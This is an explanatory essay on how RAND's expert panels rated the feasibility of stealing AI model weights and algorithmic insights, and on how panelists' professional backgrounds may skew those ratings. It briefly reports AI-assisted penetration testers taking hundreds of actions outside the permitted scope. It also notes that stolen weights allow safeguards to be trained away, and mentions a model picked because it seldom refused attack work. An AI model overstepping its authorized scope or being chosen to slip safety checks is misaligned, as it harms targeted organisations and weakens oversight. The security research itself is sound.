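# Choosing experts to judge attacks on AI developers: offense, defense, intelligence and vendors

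## What the panels are asked to judge, and who has sat on them

The weights of an AI model are the learned numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model, train away its safeguards and avoid any monitoring built into the developer's own service. AI developers and governments want to know how easily various attackers could steal a set of weights and what it would take to stop them. They rely largely on panels of experts, who rate how likely different kinds of attack are to succeed. One panelist may have spent a career breaking into computer systems, another defending them, and another recruiting spies or building AI, so each has seen some attacks firsthand and never encountered others. A panel's ratings can therefore depend on its makeup, meaning the shares of its members who come from each profession, type of employer and background.

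RAND, a nonprofit American research organization, has convened experts for this purpose twice. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) concerns theft of the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies much the same approach, with a different panel, to the techniques and design know-how behind the models.

### Why experts judge thefts instead of counting them

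The public record is very thin. RAND (2024) knew of one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. The best-known leak, that of Llama, which Meta built in 2023, is a poor guide to how a well-guarded model would fare. In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, a 2024 podcast interview, Nevo, who led the RAND report, explained that Meta had been giving the model to "pretty much anyone who asked nicely" and planned to release it publicly anyway.

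Better attackers leave even less evidence to count. Nevo's example in the same interview was the SolarWinds hack, in which a group tied to Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a backdoor in updates to widely used network software. The backdoor reached 18,000 organizations, and the attackers actively used it in more than 200 of them and went undetected for about 14 months. Even in this famous case, what they took is still not fully known, because governments keep such things classified and companies play them down. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of well-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public. A count of detected attacks would therefore be too low, especially for the strongest attackers.

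Pricing an attack doesn't solve the problem either, because a state that already has the necessary software flaw, staff and servers pays far less for one more operation than the flaw would cost to buy or develop. If a usable flaw in the Chrome browser costs $500,000, an analyst who rules out every attacker with less to spend on the operation could wrongly exclude that state.

That leaves asking people who might know. The best reason to ask them is that some have seen unpublished cases, which also makes their answers hard for outsiders to check.

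### Routes, attacker classes and the rating

RAND broke the question into pieces small enough to rate. An attack route (RAND's term is "attack vector") is one distinct way of getting closer to the weights, such as stealing a password or bribing an employee. The 2024 list has 38 of them in nine categories. Fifteen are familiar digital break-ins: running unauthorized code, misusing credentials, and defeating or bypassing the access control system. Five are specific to AI, such as imitating a model by training another on its outputs. The other 18 involve eavesdropping and hard-to-reach networks, physical entry, suppliers, or human intelligence, which means obtaining secrets by recruiting, bribing, coercing, deceiving or planting people.

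RAND then sorted attacking operations into five operational capacity classes, OC1 to OC5. Each class can do everything the classes below it can. The last column of the table gives the published ratings for one route, "bribes and cooperation".

| Class | People and time | Budget | Rating for bribery |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | 1 |
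| OC2, opportunistic professionals | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | 1 |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an employee with access | Up to $1 million | 4 |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million | 4 |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | Up to $1 billion | 5 |

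The feasibility rating runs from 1 to 5, and each point covers a fifth of the probability range. A 1 means up to a 20 percent chance of success, and a 5 means more than 80 percent. So the 4 for bribery at OC3 means a 60 to 80 percent chance.

RAND asked how likely a single operation would be to succeed against an average technology company with only the security that everyone has. An operation succeeds if it directly helps the attacker toward the weights, even when other steps remain. A score of 4 for bribery therefore means a 60 to 80 percent chance of making that kind of progress, not of stealing the model.

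The rating also combines three judgments into one number: whether the weakness exists at the target, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would be willing to, given the cost and the risk. Each judgment calls for a different kind of expert, and hardly anyone is all three. Defenders, who build, run or monitor an organization's protections, can judge whether the weakness exists. Offensive operators, who break into systems for a living, either for a state or as authorized testers, are better placed to judge whether an attacker could exploit it. Intelligence officers, who have collected or analyzed secret information for a government or worked to stop foreign services from doing so, are better placed to judge whether the attacker would be willing.

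RAND defined its ratings in two different ways. In its guidance on interpreting the scores, it wrote that a rating represents whichever actor in the class is most capable of the attack. In the note under the table of scores, it wrote that the rating is for "a single arbitrary actor" from the class. For OC3, the two definitions could lead to very different ratings, because RAND put disgruntled employees in the same class as criminal hacking groups, on the ground that defending against either takes a comparable investment. The experts received the guidance during the feedback rounds, so most of them probably had the most capable actor in mind.

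The ratings describe feasibility as of 2024. RAND flagged seven routes, including social engineering and all five AI-specific ones, as liable to change very rapidly.

### How RAND got from opinions to a score

In structured expert elicitation, researchers collect judgments from several experts by a fixed procedure, usually with written reasons, feedback and a second round. RAND's 2024 procedure loosely resembled this.

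Experts also helped decide what went on the list. A route qualified if RAND found evidence that someone had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to real uses that nobody had made public.

For the ratings, RAND first asked the experts for estimates on the five-point scale. It then showed them tentative scores and asked what they would change, and finally held in-person workshops where they could discuss the scores with one another. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought mistaken. That is sensible with 190 cells to fill (38 routes for each of five classes), but it makes uncontested scores hard to interpret. Everybody may have agreed with a score, or few people in the room may have known anything about that route. The published table has one number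 per cell, with no count of raters and no measure of spread.

That number is a rounded average only in a rough sense. Some experts offered ranges or remarks in place of figures, so RAND described its scores as a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion. Somebody had to decide how much a remark weighed, and that fell to the authors. (One of the six, Dan Lahav, is chief executive of the security company that published Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a short summary of the work.)

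RAND also threw out claims that existing evidence directly disputed. Its example is an expert who calls a route infeasible for a class of attacker that has already used it several times. This reasonable filter probably nudges scores upward in practice, because a documented attack can refute a rating that is too low, but it's much harder to imagine a document that refutes one that is too high, since nobody keeps records of attacks that couldn't have worked. RAND thought that current assessments might still understate the threat.

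### What a score above 1 does

RAND used the ratings to build five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which should stop the attacker class of the same number. Under its rule, countermeasures to a route belong in the lowest level whose attacker class scores above 1 for that route. Bribery scores 1 for OC2 and 4 for OC3, so RAND left insider threats out of the threat model for SL2 and called for an insider-threat program at SL3.

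In the whole table, ten of the 38 routes first score above 1 at OC1, five at OC2, fourteen at OC3, eight at OC4, and one, military takeover, at OC5. For 28 of them, that first score is exactly 2, the lowest that counts. Eavesdropping and wiretaps, for example, scored 2 for OC3. If the experts had given them a 1, the rule would have moved the countermeasures up to SL4, and a company aiming for SL3 could have skipped them. Because the scores are rounded, a fairly small change in who answered might be enough to turn a 2 into a 1.

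The cutoff is also more lenient than it sounds. RAND described routes that score 1 as "likely infeasible", but a 1 covers any chance of success up to 20 percent *per operation*. If an attack works one time in ten and an attacker can make ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 percent. RAND warned that repeated attempts raise the odds, but the rule does not account for them.

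RAND applied the rule flexibly, adjusting the levels over several rounds of consultation, partly to add overlapping layers of defense. The experts therefore influenced the levels through more than their scores. RAND offered the levels as guidance for security teams, not as a compliance standard.

### The 32 people RAND interviewed

RAND listed its interviewees mostly by where they worked.

| Category in the 2024 study | Interviewees |
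|---|---|
| Government national security staff specializing in information security | 6 |
| Prominent experts from the information security industry | 6 |
| Senior information security staff of frontier AI companies | 8 |
| Other senior staff of frontier AI companies | 6 |
| Independent AI experts who had worked at frontier AI organizations | 4 |
| Insider-threat experts | 2 |

Eighteen of the 32 experts were working or had worked at AI companies, and ten of those eighteen are listed in categories that aren't about security as such. Those ten would know how researchers handle weights and which restrictions a company would accept. That knowledge is useful for designing security levels, and RAND said it relied on the interviews particularly for its benchmarks and recommendations. It is less obvious what the ten would add to a rating of attacks such as physical break-ins by a foreign state.

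Offensive operators are not a separate category, but the six government specialists or the six from industry may well have included people who used to attack systems for a living. The six from industry may have come from security vendors, companies that sell security products, testing or advice. RAND thanked a number of experts by name but didn't link the names to categories or ratings.

The same goes for human intelligence and physical operations. RAND defined OC4 and OC5 as teams that draw on these professions as well as cybersecurity, yet the interviewees closest to either are two insider-threat specialists, who study or investigate the harm that people with legitimate access can do. Two of 32 interviewees is a small share when 18 of the 38 routes fall outside both ordinary digital intrusion and AI. This may be part of why opinions varied more on those routes than on digital ones.

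### The 2026 panel

The second study covers algorithmic insights, which are harder to protect than weights because an employee can reveal one in a short conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the five attacker classes and the nine categories but revised the list of routes, which now has 44 entries. Of these, 29 involve people, physical access, surveillance and hard-to-reach networks, or suppliers. Twenty experts took part, and this time the authors grouped them by area of expertise.

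| Expertise in the 2026 study | Participants |
|---|---|
| Security engineering | 4 |
| Security leadership | 4 |
| Human intelligence attacks | 3 |
| Hardware security | 3 |
| Security product management | 2 |
| Supply chain attacks | 1 |
| Radio-frequency and over-the-air attacks | 1 |
| AI research | 1 |
| AI safety | 1 |

The two lists are difficult to compare because the 2024 categories don't show how many interviewees understood human intelligence, and the 2026 categories don't show how many participants were employed by an AI company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues noted that some participants had more than one area of expertise, but the column adds up to 20, so each person seems to be counted under only one heading. "Human intelligence attacks" could describe either someone who used to recruit agents or someone who used to catch them.

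Participants first filled in worksheets, rating how feasible the routes were and how effective countermeasures would be. Ten then met for a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, under a rule against attributing remarks to individuals. The other ten contributed asynchronously. The team also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each, and later collected comments on a draft from participants and from attendees of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers.

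Not everyone's reasoning got the same treatment. The team labeled passages in the workshop notes and interview transcripts by theme and by the speaker's role, and left out of this analysis anyone who had returned only a worksheet. According to the authors, that is why the role labels don't cover every area of expertise. The areas without a label are human intelligence attacks, supply chain attacks and radio-frequency attacks, which account for five of the 20 participants. On the plainest reading, all five sent in worksheets and nothing else. Their ratings counted, but their reasons did not enter the thematic analysis. Yet one of the study's main findings is that workshop participants consistently put human intelligence first among the threats. If the plain reading is right, that emphasis came from people whose listed expertise lay elsewhere. (It may be too simple. The authors also reported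 the views of experts with intelligence backgrounds, who could be sitting under other headings.)

How the panel rated the routes is also unclear. In their chapter on method, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote that experts judged each route's feasibility on a binary scale, and that the team aggregated the answers and converted them to a five-point scale. In the next chapter, they wrote that experts rated each route from 1 to 5 for each attacker class, using an adapted version of the 2024 methodology. The methods appendix mentions the rating exercise but does not give a scale. The two descriptions could both be true if experts answered yes or no for each class and the team converted those answers into the 1 to 5 figures, but that is a guess.

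It matters which one is right. If all 20 experts think a route has a 55 percent chance of working, that is a 3 on the 2024 scale. If they were instead asked whether the route is feasible, yes or no, all 20 might say yes, which could easily convert to a 5, though the paper does not give the conversion formula. A converted score measures how many of the invited experts lean the same way.

The scores themselves would help, but they are missing from the report. It refers readers to Appendix D for the full results, but that appendix covers compartmentalization, the practice of splitting up sensitive knowledge so that few people hold all of it, and the list of tables has no table of scores. The report does include the list of routes, the participant table, the labeling scheme and a set of findings in words, for example that experts considered exposed credentials and careless configuration feasible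 routes even for OC1. The 2024 study published all 190 scores but not the professions of the people who gave them.

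## Offensive operators and defenders: what each side sees

The raters' professions matter mainly because an attack looks quite different to the operator carrying it out than to the defender whose network it targets.

### What operators learn from breaking in

Offensive operators know from their own attempts which attacks worked, which failed, and how several minor weaknesses can combine into a serious break-in. For example, a forgotten test server with a default password is a minor problem until someone finds an administrator's login stored on it. Operators also know how much work their attacks took, which outsiders find very hard to estimate. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) mentions earlier work in which the highest cost estimate for offensive operations was about a million times the lowest.

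Most of this knowledge concerns targets that someone else chose. Lohn says one of the attacker's usual advantages is the freedom to choose whom to strike, when, and for what purpose. An authorized tester lacks this freedom because the client sets the target, the dates and the limits.

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, watched ten professionals work under such conditions. Penetration testing means trying to break into a system with its owner's permission. Each participant had about ten hours to test a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. All ten found at least one critical flaw that gave system or administrator access. But the IT department knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that it would normally have blocked, and the rules forbade phishing. The test therefore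 showed participants that the network had serious flaws, but not whether anyone would have caught a real intruder exploiting them.

They also found different flaws in the same network, 49 in all. Most participants found two of these, but most of the others were each found by only one or two people. Six of the ten found a flaw in a remote-management server with a modern web page. An older server had the same flaw, but current browsers refused to load its page, and the humans gave up. An AI agent working from the command line got in. Anyone who had tried the older server in a browser could have told a panel, in good faith, that attacking it was infeasible.

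Operators specialize, too. *Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023) draws on interviews with twelve offensive practitioners, including one who tested web systems and did social engineering and another who worked on industrial equipment and corporate account directories. One former operator on a panel therefore doesn't cover offense in general. Temperament may also affect which techniques an operator has tried and can vouch for. In *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (2025), participants who scored higher on a measure of risk-seeking made more use of techniques for gaining initial access and collecting data.

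### What defenders can and can't see

Defenders know things about a network that an attacker has to discover, such as which controls are switched on, which exceptions somebody granted for convenience, and where the valuable data sits. *Towards a More Systematic Approach to Secure Systems Design and Analysis* (2013) describes an exercise with six technical experts from CESG, then the British government's authority on information security. The creator of an imaginary system explained it to them with diagrams and answered their questions. They worked out ten complete attacks and rated the difficulty of each step, but they were still partly guessing, because they lacked much of the detail needed for a precise rating, which someone who ran such a system every day would have had.

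Lohn rightly counts the ability to observe one's own network as a defensive advantage, but a defender's records contain only the attacks that somebody noticed. RAND wrote that most advanced, persistent intruders stay for years before anyone discovers them. Software flaws can also stay hidden for years. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Ablon and Bogart, analyzes RAND's data on more than 200 zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. Many were still secret when RAND obtained the data. On average, 6.9 years passed between a flaw's first private discovery and its public disclosure, according to Defense Daily's *RAND Study Finds Zero-Day Software Vulnerabilities Have A Lifespan of Almost Seven Years*. During that time, whoever holds the flaw knows that the attack works on fully updated machines, which their defenders have good reason to think are safe from it.

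### Which way each side is likely to err

On this account, operators should tend to rate attacks too high, because they remember the break-ins that worked and in authorized tests may not have had to worry about getting caught. Defenders should tend to rate attacks too low, because their logs are full of failed attempts by weak attackers who constantly scan the internet, while the successful attacks that defenders missed aren't in the logs.

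The gap between what operators and defenders see should be widest for the strongest attackers, whom defenders seldom detect. RAND's experts did agree much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. But the methods of leading states are secret from nearly everyone, so this isn't strong evidence of a split between the professions.

RAND also said that even some senior security experts are unaware of certain offensive tools or assume they are infeasible, especially the tools of well-funded states. Cheap tools can surprise people too, and RAND gives the example of a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. An expert who has never heard of a tool will probably give a low score to an attack route that uses it. But RAND didn't say how many experts were unaware of such tools or dismissed them, or whether those experts were mostly defenders.

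It is sometimes unclear whether an expert's rating is too high or too low. An operator may overrate a favorite technique and underrate one that clients never allow. A defender's low rating may be right, because the defender knows of an obstacle that no outsider has run into yet. Suppose a company's staff can use the model but no ordinary account can copy the weights. An operator who has broken into twenty other companies wouldn't know that, and would give too high a rating to stealing the weights through a staff account.

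Whether the obstacle should count depends on the company being attacked. RAND assumes an average technology company, with an extra defense only where the attack route consists of defeating that defense. A defender who pictures a well-guarded employer, or an operator who pictures an unusually careless client, is therefore answering a different question from RAND's.

*Exploring how Component Factors and their Uncertainty Affect Judgements of Risk* (2019) provides some evidence about which gaps in knowledge make experts unsure. Experts rated single steps of an attack, and were less certain of a step's overall difficulty when they were less certain of its inherent difficulty, the availability of tools, how often such attacks occur, and how easily an attacker could go unnoticed. Operators are well placed to judge the tools, and defenders see more of how often attacks occur. Judging how easily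 an attacker could go unnoticed takes both, because the operator knows what happened and the defender knows what set off an alarm.

### Estimates checked against real attacks

The best available test of such judgments is small, and its result doesn't fit the argument above. *Success Rate of Remote Code Execution Attacks* (Holm, Sommestad and colleagues, 2012) used an international exercise in which 16 attackers (the red team) tried to break into networks run by six teams of defenders (the blue teams). Before the exercise, the researchers gave both sides a questionnaire, which 15 people completed. The paper's wording suggests that none of them came from the red team, so they were probably all defenders.

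The respondents imagined attacking a machine in a blue team's network and estimated the chance of running their own code on it. The eight scenarios varied in whether the attacker could already use the targeted service as a legitimate user, how severe a flaw the attacker could exploit, and whether the machine had a common form of memory protection.

Holm and colleagues could check only one scenario, in which the attacker had user access and a severe flaw to exploit, and the machine lacked the protection. A model fitted to the experts' answers predicted that 80.5 percent of attempts would succeed, but the red team in the exercise succeeded in 56 of 169, or 33 percent. Individual estimates for this scenario ranged from 50 to 99 percent, so every respondent's estimate was above the observed rate. If the respondents were all defenders, they overrated the attackers by a wide margin.

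The margin may be smaller than it looks, because the researchers didn't know whether the red team had user access to each service it attacked. If the team had no access, the same model predicts about 52 percent, which is still too high but much closer.

A larger difficulty is what counts as an attack. Holm and colleagues counted roughly each run of an exploit as an attempt, but some respondents may have had in mind a series of runs with adjustments between them. The true success rate under that definition was 100 percent, because the red team compromised every type of system at least once, so the same answers were too low. RAND's raters faced this problem on a larger scale, because a year-long OC4 operation can include thousands of individual tries. An expert who thinks about one try will give a much lower rating than an expert who thinks about the whole year.

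The average covers wide variation between types of system. The red team succeeded in seven of nine attempts on one type, an external firewall, and in one of 18 on another. An expert with experience of only one of these could badly misjudge the other.

Holm and colleagues also needed records from both sides to calculate a success rate. Network monitoring recorded the attempts but couldn't show which had succeeded, so the researchers relied on the red team's screenshots and on observers who sat with the attackers.

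No published study appears to have had operators and defenders separately rate the routes to model weights and then checked which group was more accurate. Other panels don't fill this gap. *D-Score* (2023), for instance, reports experts' views on how easily attacks on internet-connected devices can be detected. Its respondents averaged 2.75 years of defensive and 1.23 years of offensive experience, and one person can have done both jobs. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) uses a better design for AI systems, comparing their success at exploiting and at repairing the same vulnerability, so that attackers and defenders can't have different cases in mind. A panel's organizers could at least give both professions the same detailed case.

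### Experience goes out of date

Holm and Sommestad (2017), in *So long, and thanks for only using readily available scripts*, tried ready-made attack tools 1,223 times and succeeded eight times, always with the same tool. They concluded that such attacks were still too complicated for novices who couldn't adjust the tools themselves. An expert could fairly have cited this as a reason to give amateurs a low rating, but the reason is much weaker now that AI models can do much of the adjusting.

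In the university test, Lin and colleagues ran AI agents on the same network as the ten professionals. One version of ARTEMIS, a system they built, outscored nine of the professionals. It cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional, but a version costing $18 an hour outscored half of the humans. Both versions submitted more false findings than the humans. Both used models from 2025, which stronger ones have since replaced.

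A later experiment is more useful for judging operators' memories, because it compares what similar people can do with and without AI. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched 40 people in pairs, mainly by penetration-testing experience, and gave each person eight hours to attack a copy of the same network. One member of each pair could use an AI coding agent.

| Result | Without AI | With AI |
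|---|---|---|
| Average number of valid findings | 5.6 | 15.3 |
| Participants who got into the outer zone | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Participants who got into the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

The agent ran on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which the researchers chose partly because it rarely interrupted such work on safety grounds. Attackers with a stronger model would probably do better. An operator who last broke into networks in 2022 may still expect odds like those in the left-hand column.

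Older skills are still valuable. The highest individual scorer worked without AI, and the unaided group found 16 flaws that the other group missed, 11 of them rated high or critical. The agent working alone made 22 findings but never reached the internal network. Recruiting only people who use the latest tools could also limit the range of experience. Yu and colleagues noticed that participants using the same AI setup tended to follow similar paths of attack, so ten operators who all rely on one model may have less independent experience than ten who work differently.

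Defenders' experience also goes out of date, because they learned what an intrusion looks like mostly from human intruders. They may have had less practice with AI that acts alone. In *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), 17 percent of the 47 offensive systems kept some form of human approval, compared with 86 percent of the 35 defensive ones. These systems come from the research literature, so the figures are only weak evidence about working security teams.

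Some old estimates may still be high enough. Participants with AI took 505 actions against targets outside the permitted scope, compared with eight by those without it, although four people accounted for most of them. An intruder who strays like this may be easier to catch, but only defenders who have watched AI agents on their own networks would know.

For ordinary intrusions, the people with current knowledge are probably those who still do the work. Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people with penetration-testing experience, and 95 percent had used AI tools for it in the previous year, though the survey circulated through public security communities and personal contacts, so it may have attracted AI users. The respondents' median experience was only three years, so a panel that invites people for their seniority could easily miss them. But three years of authorized testing doesn't teach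 anyone how a state runs an operation with 1,000 staff. For OC5, a former state operator with slightly outdated knowledge may be the best rater available.

RAND's 2024 ratings predate both experiments, and the 2026 study's workshop took place before either was published. The scores for OC1 and OC2 are probably the least reliable, because AI supplies the technical skill that those attackers lacked.

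### Stolen credentials from both sides

Stolen credentials, such as an employee's password, make a good test case because both professions know them well. RAND lists four routes of this kind: social engineering, cracking passwords, using exposed credentials, and expanding an attacker's existing access.

Operators, including those working for states, commonly get in by using valid accounts. *Towards Principled Analysis and Mitigation of Space Cyber Risks* (2025) cites an attack on the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee in which APT28, a Russian state hacking group, used valid accounts in all six steps. Lin and colleagues gave their ten professionals ordinary student accounts, so the test began roughly where an attacker would be after stealing credentials, and all ten found a critical flaw. The experts in Holm and colleagues' study, who were probably defenders, also considered accounts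 important. In their model, user access raised an attack's chance of success by 28 percentage points, more than any other factor.

An operator could reasonably give the route a 5. But a login that opens only one employee's calendar would not count as a success, because it brings nobody closer to the weights. The experiment by Yu and colleagues wasn't specifically about credentials, but it shows how much the score depends on what counts as success. Every participant got into the outer zone, which would be a 5 on RAND's scale. Only 15 percent of those without AI got into the internal network, which would be a 1, compared with 65 percent of those with AI, which would be a 4.

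Defenders know which accounts can reach the weights, whether a password is enough without a physical security key, and how many suspicious logins the company blocked last year. The number of blocked logins is the least informative of these. An intruder with the right password looks like an employee, so the most successful thefts are the least likely to have caused an alert. Defenders' knowledge of permissions is much more valuable, because an offensive operator can't see them from outside.

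An operator and a defender could give very different ratings without disagreeing about any fact. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an OC3 group has a 90 percent chance of getting a working login. At an average company, there is a 50 percent chance that the login leads toward the weights, and then a 70 percent chance that nobody stops the intruder in time. Multiplying these gives about 32 percent, a rating of 2. An operator who thinks mainly about getting the login would say 5. A defender whose own employer restricts access, so that only one login in ten leads toward the weights, would get about 6 percent and say 1. The average of their ratings is 3, which is also wrong. Asking for the three probabilities separately would show where the raters differ and which of them is in a position to know.

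## Intelligence officers and insider-threat specialists: judging physical, surveillance and human routes

Professions disagree most visibly about physical protection. Experts in the 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues discussed defenses such as soundproofed rooms, facilities shielded to keep in electromagnetic signals, and measures against side-channel attacks, which use physical traces such as a machine's power use to recover secret data. Some experts with a traditional cybersecurity background doubted that these defenses were necessary or worth their cost, while experts from the intelligence community mostly considered them essential against states.

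This is the most direct evidence in either RAND study that background affects judgment, but the only quantities given are "some" and "mostly". The 2026 team's role labels didn't include intelligence work, so readers can't count the people on each side. Neither study published ratings by profession, so the gap between the two groups on a given route could be half a point or three points.

The experts were also disagreeing about defenses, which isn't quite the same as disagreeing about attacks. A security engineer may accept that a foreign service could pick up a computer's signals from across the street and still think the money for preventing it would do more good elsewhere. Or the engineer may have been thinking of criminals and the intelligence officer of a state. In either case, the two might give the same rating to an OC5 side-channel attack. In a related dispute over lost productivity,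 neither side generally challenged the other's facts.

### Where the 2024 experts agreed and disagreed

The 2024 study did ask about attacks, and its experts disagreed most where few of them are likely to have had firsthand experience. According to RAND, their opinions varied relatively little on ordinary digital routes but widely on hard-to-reach data and networks, physical access, suppliers and human intelligence. They also disagreed more about OC4 and OC5 than about the weaker attacker classes.

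RAND named side-channel attacks and direct access to a large supply of zero-days as two routes that drew especially mixed opinions. The zero-day route is thoroughly digital, so a lack of expertise in buildings or spies doesn't seem to explain all the disagreement. Few attackers are thought capable of either route, and those who are keep quiet about it. The important difference between experts may therefore be whether they have had access to secrets. A corporate security manager who knows locks and guards well would help a panel judge a break-in, but probably couldn't settle an argument about side channels.

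Some of the agreement about weak attackers also comes from the scale. For amateurs, 28 of the 38 routes scored 1. An expert who thinks an amateur has a 2 percent chance of success and one who thinks the chance is 18 percent both score the route 1, although one estimate is nine times the other.

Experts disagreed fundamentally about the strongest attackers. Some thought the SL3 protections would be enough against every class of attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Most agreed, however, that the feasibility of the AI-specific routes was very uncertain. A panel can honestly report shared uncertainty as a wide range. When experts hold firm but opposite views, it helps to know what each of them has seen.

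### What intelligence officers have seen

Intelligence officers may know of operations that never became public. Outsiders occasionally learn something about the scale, as from a 2013 *Washington Post* report, cited by RAND, that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. Officers who worked on such operations know what a few of them involved, how long they took and why some failed. Those who recruited agents also know how many people refused, which hardly anyone else knows.

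"Intelligence officer" covers very different jobs, though. An analyst who wrote about foreign elections may know little more about planting microphones than a well-read journalist. A counterintelligence officer has seen foreign operations that were detected, and a former recruiter has seen one service's methods from the inside. A panel rating bribery and bugging therefore needs people who have worked on those methods.

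Secret knowledge has already affected what the panels considered, since a few advanced state methods got onto RAND's list through experts' testimony about unpublished uses. But two witnesses from the same service may be describing the same operation, and if neither is free to discuss it, the other panelists can't find out. An officer may also give a rating of "4" without being able to say why. The others must then defer to the rating or ignore it, and both are poor ways to settle a disagreement.

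In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added six routes that they considered specific to algorithmic insights. Five of them involve people or surveillance: watching from outside a building, watching from inside it, reading over someone's shoulder, exploiting former employees, and elicitation (drawing information out of someone in conversation). The authors identified the new routes by consulting experts who had called for matching defenses and by drawing on their own experience of intelligence operations. The additions may show what people with that background notice. They also reflect what the attackers want, since a spy can read an idea off a screen, which is impossible with terabytes of weights.

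The same career can distort an officer's ratings. An officer who spent twenty years working on the most capable foreign services has mostly seen their operations against high-priority targets. RAND reserves OC5 for a handful of top-priority operations, while the leading states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. An officer who mainly remembers the OC5 operations may overrate what an OC4 operation can do.

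The operations an officer remembers are also a selected group, because planners presumably drop many hopeless ideas before anyone tries them. The success rate among launched operations should therefore be higher than the rate among all the operations a service might consider against an AI company. RAND's rating is supposed to allow for this by including whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead, which an officer who thinks only of launched operations leaves out.

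Intelligence officers also have good reason to focus on worst cases, since a missed attack can do far more harm than a false warning. That focus is sensible when deciding what to prepare for, but a feasibility rating should be an estimate of probability. For these reasons, one would expect intelligence officers to rate state attacks as more feasible than they are. No published study has tested this for attacks on AI developers, but researchers have tested other judgments by intelligence staff.

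### How accurate intelligence forecasts have been

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts by 15 Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa, taken from reports written between 2005 and 2011. A typical forecast gave a 10 percent chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Subject experts from outside the analysts' unit then determined what had happened.

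The analysts did very well, putting the probability on the correct side of 50 percent in 94 percent of cases. Their forecasts explained 76 percent of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20 percent for the best forecasters in Philip Tetlock's earlier study of political experts. Experience helped too. When an event that happened was paired with one that didn't, senior analysts had given the higher probability to the one that happened about 95 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for junior analysts.

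Their main fault was underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than they predicted, and events they called unlikely happened less often. On average, their probabilities were 12.7 percentage points away from the observed frequencies. Mandel and Barnes cut this to 4.6 points with a simple correction that, for example, changed every 75 percent to 90 and every 25 percent to 10.

A similar habit could change ratings on RAND's scale, where a 10 percent chance is a 1 and a 25 percent chance is a 2. That difference can move countermeasures to another security level, so a cautious analyst could make an unlikely attack look worth defending against without being alarmist. The same caution would lower the rating of a likely attack from a 5 to a 4. Underconfidence was greater on questions that were harder or more important to policymakers, and the theft of an AI model by a state is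 surely both. Still, Mandel and Barnes advised other intelligence organizations to study their own forecasts before copying the correction, and this applies even more to a panel of strangers.

The study doesn't settle whether intelligence staff exaggerate threats. The average forecast probability was within one percentage point of the overall rate at which the forecast events occurred, but some of those events were things not happening, such as a president not winning an election. An analyst who feared the worst would have given some events too high a probability and others too low, and the errors could have canceled out in the average.

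There are also good reasons not to carry the result over to a panel on stolen weights:

- The analysts forecast political developments in regions they knew well, often with postgraduate degrees and experience of working or traveling there. They weren't estimating whether a bribe or a hidden microphone would work.
- Managers reviewed every forecast, and analysts normally consulted other experts and officials. A panelist filling in a worksheet alone has no such help.
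- Mandel and Barnes left out conditional forecasts, those of the form "if X happens, then Y is likely", which made up 15 percent of the judgments in the reports. A feasibility rating has exactly this form: *if* a leading state tries bribery, it will probably succeed.

The researchers also excluded forecasts too vague to check, about a fifth of those that gave a numerical probability. Accuracy remained good when they included these forecasts and coded their outcomes as partway between happening and not happening, so the exclusions probably don't explain the result. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 more forecasts. The 2,013 that the researchers could code used words such as "likely", which they translated into numbers. These forecasts were again accurate and underconfident.

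Translating words into numbers has its own risks. In research comparing American intelligence reports with a prediction market, readers estimated the probability each report implied. *Too Soon to Tell If the US Intelligence Community Prediction Market Is More Accurate Than Intelligence Reports*, a commentary on that work, points out that these estimates correlated strongly with the readers' own forecasts, so some readers may have been recording their own opinions. RAND's researchers had to make similar translations when experts offered remarks instead of scores, which intelligence officers who can't discuss cases may be especially likely to do.

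Good forecasts also don't show that intelligence training made them good. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue that the profession's standards for good analysis are only loosely based on research into judgment. They suggest, as hypotheses to test, that some recommended practices may make analysis worse.

### Framing and confidence

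Reyna, Chick and colleagues (2014) report a less flattering result in *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making*. They gave 30 problems about risky choices to intelligence agents, college students and other adults. The groups comprised 36 agents, 63 students and 54 college-educated adults, according to Jarrett (2013) in *Intelligence agents more prone to irrational decision making than students*.

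In one problem, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. Participants could save 200 for certain, or take a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another version described the same choice in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. The gamble saves 200 people on average in both versions, so the wording shouldn't affect anyone's choice.

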